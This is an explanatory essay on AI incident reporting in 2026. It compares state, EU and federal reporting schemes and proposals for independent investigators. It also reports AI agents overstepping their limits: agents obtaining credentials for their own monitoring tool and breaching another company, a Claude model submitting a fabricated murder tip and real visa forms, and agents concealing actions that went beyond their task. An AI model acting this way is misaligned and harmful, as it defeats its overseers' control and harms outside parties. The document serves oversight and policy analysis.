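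Published evaluations inform customers, regulators and other laboratories, but can mislead them if another model marks the answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. One judge from Alibaba marked a small model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and a larger one from Meta as 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which needed no judge, the smaller model scored 41 per cent and Meta's scored 51, so a reader relying on the judge's marks would have picked the wrong model. An inexpensive remedy is for the evaluator to have people mark a sample of the answers and publish how far the judge was off.

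### The overseer as part of the system

Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, starts from the control loop rather than the number of checks. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues apply it to a person who supervises a system containing AI. Their table links features of AI, such as its speed or possible pursuit of unintended goals, to ways the person's control could fail.

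The overseer's main control action is to stop the agent. OpenAI's staff did not do this in June, lifted a stop too soon in early July and acted too late on 19 July. The remaining error in STPA's list is stopping a harmless run, which wastes work and can teach people to ignore alarms. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult because AI can act much faster than the people supervising it. A faster alert helps little if the recipient then needs an hour to find out who is allowed to stop the run.

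They also point out that the AI can affect other parts of the loop, including the sensors people use to watch it. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. A team that asked beforehand what the agents could change about their own overseer might have found that connection and removed it. A second monitor with credentials in the same place would not have helped. STPA's most useful contribution here is to direct attention to the connection between the agent and the check.

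There is little evidence that STPA works better than other methods for AI. Barrett and colleagues did not compare it with other methods, though they cite one earlier application to AI in which STPA could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. They also say that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard. They left out systems with several interacting agents, so their table does not cover what happened on the message board.

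In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers test components, such as a model or a filter, and then treat the results as evidence about the whole system. In the disasters they discuss, including Challenger and Three Mile Island, people knew about the hazards, but the organisation gave them no effective way to act. Kroll and colleagues therefore reject the idea that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions.

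That agrees with Hopkins about Three Mile Island, but Perrow's complaint about hindsight applies to it, because Kroll and colleagues started from disasters and looked back for warnings. Their point about components does not depend on those cases, however. Kohli's judges were each right about two-thirds of the time, and testing them one at a time would not have shown that nine of them together were worth only two independent judges.

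They are also more specific than most critics about what an organisation should do. They doubt that appointing an official sceptic helps much, since experiments on teams have found that people discount dissent they regard as a formality. They think the organisation should instead agree beforehand that a certain concern will settle the question. Their example is the "error budget" that large internet companies use. A company that promises to keep a service running 99.9 per cent of the time allows itself about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the engineers have used up that time, they postpone new features. Managers can overrule them, but the rules are designed to make this awkward, and the managers must account for it afterwards.

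An AI laboratory could adopt a similar rule, such as stopping testing after two unexplained cases of agents reaching something outside their task. OpenAI had two such cases before July. The comparison has limits because an internet company loses money during every outage and can count the minutes exactly, while a laboratory may gain from continuing a test and can argue about whether an event was unexplained. The laboratory would therefore have to define the events before the test began and let someone who does not depend on the test's results count them.

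## Reporting and investigating AI incidents: the rules and proposals of 2026

Lawmakers who require companies to report AI incidents have to decide what counts as one, as does a laboratory that limits how many unexplained events it will accept. Several reporting schemes existed by late 2026, but the accidents AI companies had that year were milder and stranger than the deaths and disasters that the laws mostly covered.

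GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned about recent incidents from AI companies, independent researchers, government testers and the firms that AI agents had broken into. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the incidents had not become public through those laws.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

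On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on unintended behaviour by its models in testing. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists four kinds: exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms on websites, getting round requirements for tokens or fees, and using short web addresses to evade other limits. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had reported in the summer, when its models gained access to the systems of three organisations.

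*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which a practice copy of a US government form failed to load, so an AI model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications, processed none of them, and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page that asked for tips about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*,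 the company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

The White House responded the same day through its new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), which told companies that they must disclose incidents and repair the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for ignoring it. Within a week, the force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for the reports. On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents.

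### Six schemes compared

The table adds two state laws, the European rules and a Senate bill to these two federal efforts. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish a company for what it reports.

| Scheme and status | What counts | Near misses | Deadline | Who receives the report | Power to compel evidence | Who else learns | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks | No | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office | No independent investigator | The public, through anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests, but no safe harbour |
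| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | No | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No independent investigator | The public, through the office's yearly reports | No safe harbour |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, in force | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure | Not on their own | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European AI Office | The AI Office can demand documents and access to models | No routine sharing with other developers | Confidential handling, but no safe harbour |
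| White House demand, October 2026, with the process still in design | Breaches, hacks and other incidents involving AI models | Not stated | Immediately | The Super Intelligence Force | None announced | Affected parties | None announced |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026, voluntary | "Control incidents" | Yes | None | NIST and the NSA | None | Affected parties, other firms in the supply chain and, where appropriate, the public | None |
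| Senator Markey's bill, introduced but not law | Major cybersecurity incidents | Voluntary, anonymised reports | None for voluntary reports | A new five-member board | Subpoenas | The public, through published findings | Anonymity for near-miss reports |

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to tell each other privately about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether it has led one company to learn from another's failure.

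The schemes treat the year's best-known incidents quite differently. Some entries below are judgements, because no authority has ruled on them.

| Scheme | Hugging Face breach | Visa forms | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Below the threshold, according to officials | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because nobody was hurt |
| European Union | OpenAI notified the authorities | Probably not serious enough | Probably not serious enough |
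| Federal practices | A control incident | Probably a control incident | Arguable |
| Markey's board | Could investigate if the breach counts as major | Probably not, since the model used a public form | Probably not, since the model used a public form |

In California, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When hundreds of agents attacked another company, OpenAI had no duty to tell California, where it is based. A state may reasonably want to hear only about the worst events because its emergency office has limited staff, but a regulator with this threshold would probably hear nothing until the damage was severe.

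### Control incidents and near misses

Three agencies wrote the federal practices: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. According to National Law Review, the practices define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or keep people in charge. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

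An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was.

A control incident doesn't have to harm anyone, so this definition is much broader than an earlier one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD as limiting AI incidents to events that lead to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these a hazard. The visa forms were at most a hazard under the OECD's definition, but Hoefer thinks they look a lot like a control incident.

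The federal definition would also have covered an earlier event at OpenAI. Its agents reached the internet without permission around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That was at least a near miss and probably a control incident. Reporting it to NIST would not by itself have stopped the July tests, but someone would have had to write down what the agents had done, and the people who handled the July outage might have read that account.

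The police tip is harder to classify because Anthropic's instructions listed several forbidden actions but didn't mention forms. Whether it counts as a control incident depends on whether a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case was implicit. Most people would say it was. But a company could reduce its count of control incidents by giving its agents vaguer instructions, so whoever applies the definition should ask what a sensible operator would have wanted.

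The definition also deliberately excludes agents that follow malicious text hidden on a web page (prompt injection) and models with a secret backdoor, because it treats an action as instructed if the operator or an attacker directed it. This distinction is useful for research, since a tricked agent needs a different repair from one that exceeds its task unprompted. But it complicates reporting, because investigators may need days to tell which kind they have. A company should probably report an incident before classifying it.

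Ordinary mistakes are missing too, because an agent that gives a hospital the wrong dose while staying within its task has not escaped anyone's control. MeriTalk reports that NIST may write separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, but that NIST's road map sets no deadlines.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the victims were not training or evaluating agents when agents reached their systems. He wants companies to keep their own records of what agents do inside their systems, and to store those records where the agents can't reach them. He has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sound. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion into its systems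 before OpenAI did.

Several of the ten practices seem to address OpenAI's mistakes. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before tests start or resume. Staff should replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and should keep monitors and logs where agents cannot change them. People should verify key facts, and models from outside the family under investigation should cross-check them. METR's reviewers had instead relied on one of the models under investigation, though Kohli's results suggest that another developer's model might have shared many of its blind spots.

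### How long the news took

A report can't protect anyone until the company knows about the incident and tells the people affected. The dates below come from OpenAI, the Philadelphia police, the State Department and the White House.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected party heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion |
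| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

The department's one form from May went unreported for more than four months. The delay for the 19 forms from August is uncertain, because PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to 2025 and other accounts give no year. It was either five to ten weeks or more than thirteen months, and the longer delay would be much more worrying.

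Anthropic took 81 days to pass the tip to the Philadelphia police, who called the delay "unacceptable". It did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, and it called the police nine days after finding it. California's 15-day clock starts when a company discovers an incident, so if the tip had counted under that law, Anthropic would have met the deadline and the police would still have waited 81 days. New York's 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by at most six days.

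Faster detection would therefore bring most of the possible improvement, but none of these deadlines covers it. Companies that want to shorten the wait would have to search their test records promptly, and a law could require them to say how soon after each test they search them.

Evidence can also be lost when notice is slow. According to the TechRadar article, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, while OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. If both had kept logs for 90 days, Philadelphia would have had nine days left to save its records, and the State Department's logs from May would already have been gone.

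### GovAI's recommendations and an independent investigator

GovAI makes seven recommendations for state and European rules. The right-hand column applies each of them to the Hugging Face breach.

| Recommendation | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Staff found the agents' message board two weeks before the breach, and no rule made OpenAI report it |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release |
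| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR investigated by invitation, and OpenAI set the dates it covered |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Rebuilding the shared service erased the agents' earlier messages |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI has not published what its staff wrote about the June alert |
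| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | OpenAI chose its own repairs, and no reporting law made an outsider check them |

Covering tests and internal use looks like the most urgent change, because nearly all the incidents described here happened there. It also adds little burden, since it only extends existing duties to a different stage of a model's lifecycle.

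Requiring reports of near misses is more difficult. The American nuclear regulator once could not analyse all the event reports it received, and AI tests can produce far more. If a law required a report whenever an agent tried a forbidden action and failed, one evaluation could generate thousands. The law would need a narrower trigger, such as an agent gaining access outside its task, and whoever received the reports would need enough analysts to read them.

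Even a careful report may leave out the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues group possible causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the tools available, and errors in the agent's own reasoning. The visa form incident could involve all three. The practice form failed to load, which is a contextual factor. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks whatever the obstacle. The model may also have mistaken the real site for part of the test, or recognised that it was real and carried on. An investigator would need the model's written reasoning to determine which of these happened, and public databases usually lack it because companies consider it sensitive.

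Investigators can't always reproduce the event either, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems that more than 400 participants discussed at a NIST workshop in May 2026. Engineers can often retest a broken valve, but the log may be the only record of an agent's decision, which makes GovAI's recommendation about keeping data especially important.

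Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, for Congress to create a federal investigator for serious AI incidents. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face breach did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", and no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They would model the new body on the NTSB, which investigates air crashes. It could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it would investigate only after clear triggers, keep to that incident and guard certain confidential information.

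The proposal would fix the main weakness of the METR review, because an investigator with these powers could have demanded the staff messages that OpenAI has not released. The investigator still could not have made OpenAI act on what the messages showed, just as the NTSB cannot order the FAA to move a helicopter route.

Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a similar body. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would have no regulatory role and would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, near misses and failures of oversight. Despite the board's name, this scope would leave out AI incidents that involve no cyberattack, such as a model inventing a witness statement on a public web page. Congress could fix this by giving the board authority over control incidents as well.

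### What companies stand to lose by reporting

Hoefer points out that a useful report can put the company that writes it at legal risk. It may explain what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and a plaintiff or prosecutor could use those facts against the company. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI calls the case meritless. The federal practices do not mention legal privilege, and the lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to run investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate. A company that follows this advice may well produce a more guarded report.

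GovAI proposes a safe harbour, and the existing one for pilots shows that such protection can be narrow. An AI version could stop regulators from fining a company on the basis of an incident report it filed promptly, while leaving victims free to sue using logs and other evidence. American law already keeps the NTSB's conclusions about a crash out of damages suits. A narrow safe harbour would not remove every reason for silence, because plaintiffs could still use a report to find evidence. But a broader immunity would let a careless company protect itself by reporting its mistakes, which seems worse.

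Publishing details can also help attackers, since a full account of how agents escaped a test environment could be useful to anyone trying to break into one. The usual solution is to vary how much information each audience gets and when. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) refers to getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors". In practice, a company would tell the maker of the faulty software at once, other laboratories soon afterwards, and the public after the repair. OpenAI followed part of this sequence when it reported the flaw in its shared service to the software's developer.

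However, secrecy can last longer than the danger. Anthropic's October report did not name the organisations its models had affected, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* says that some of them had asked not to be named. The State Department and the police gave the public the details of the visa forms and the tip. A fixed date for publishing withheld details, extended only for flaws that remain unfixed, would limit this problem.

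The objection that companies may look less is harder to answer, because a law that punishes companies for what they find gives them a reason not to search. Anthropic found most of these cases because it began reviewing its transcripts in July, first from cybersecurity tests and then more widely for milder behaviour. The police rebuked it and the White House warned it. A competitor that had never searched would have had nothing to disclose and no bad publicity.

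Outsiders can catch some of what a company misses. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. But Philadelphia's spam filter treated the false tip as junk, so nobody there knew what they had received. Outsiders will tend to miss incidents like this, which have little visible effect. Requiring companies to search for incidents, with outside auditors checking a sample of the transcripts, would therefore uncover more of them than a heavier penalty for late reports. Regulators could also be more lenient about incidents that a company found itself than about ones that a victim found first.

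### Reports are not rates

A rising number of reports may mean that AI agents are becoming more dangerous, that more of them are running, or that people are looking harder for incidents. Suppose a company reports 10 incidents in a year when its agents work for 1 million hours, and 30 the next year, when they work for 6 million. The count has tripled, but the rate has halved from 10 incidents per million hours to 5, which a reader would miss without knowing the hours.

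Public counts for 2026 have this problem and also differ in the numerator. The TechRadar article says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, but the writer's own tally is probably over 80.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found four cases of models reaching the open internet, or about one in 120 million transcripts. Readers can infer little about risk from this rate without knowing in how many of those transcripts the model had both a chance to reach the internet and a reason to try. If it had both in only 100,000, the rate among those would be one in 25,000. The number of cases found also depends on what the search was looking for. Anthropic found many more when it later searched for less serious behaviour.

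Reporting rules should require companies to disclose usage alongside incidents, broken down by how much the agent could do. For tests, companies could report how many runs had internet access and how many did not. Aviation authorities can calculate the rate of close approaches because they also count flights. Companies may resist because usage figures are commercially sensitive, but a regulator could receive them in confidence and publish only the rates.

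Reports are useful even without incident rates. One detailed report can show that a shared download service lets agents communicate with each other, and any laboratory can then check whether it has the same connection.

### What the reports have changed

Public databases of AI incidents predate the current laws and have had much less support. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* describes databases that relied mainly on citizen reports, volunteer data entry, and uncertain donations. These databases record public failures but rarely contain the logs needed to find a cause.

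METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more specialised list of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree. People who design monitors can test them against this real behaviour. The list can't show how often agents deceive their users, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and wrote up.

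The companies that had the incidents have made the clearest practical changes. Anthropic stopped the automated testing process that produced the police tip and added a validation step for later tests. According to the report that Khaleej Times quotes, it also turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. NDTV Profit describes a narrower restriction on some kinds of access. Outside partners must now meet requirements before they test unreleased Claude models without safeguards. Turning off internet access is a form of decoupling, and it protects outsiders even from behaviour that nobody has anticipated. It also prevents Anthropic from testing how its models behave on the real web, so the company will want to reverse it.

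Anthropic's disclosure also changed federal policy within a day. The White House was not legally required to wait for a death, and one embarrassing report prompted it to make a demand that applies to every company. This was faster than anything the formal schemes achieved in 2026, but it depended on a company's voluntary disclosure, and the resulting duty has no published penalty.

There is much less evidence of collective learning. OpenAI's accident may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records, since Anthropic began its review in July, the month of the Hugging Face breach. It is not publicly known whether any laboratory has removed a shared service from its tests because of OpenAI's report, or whether anyone has reported a near miss to NIST under the October practices. A regulator could find out fairly easily by asking each large developer, six months after a serious report, whether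 it had the same weakness and what it did about it.
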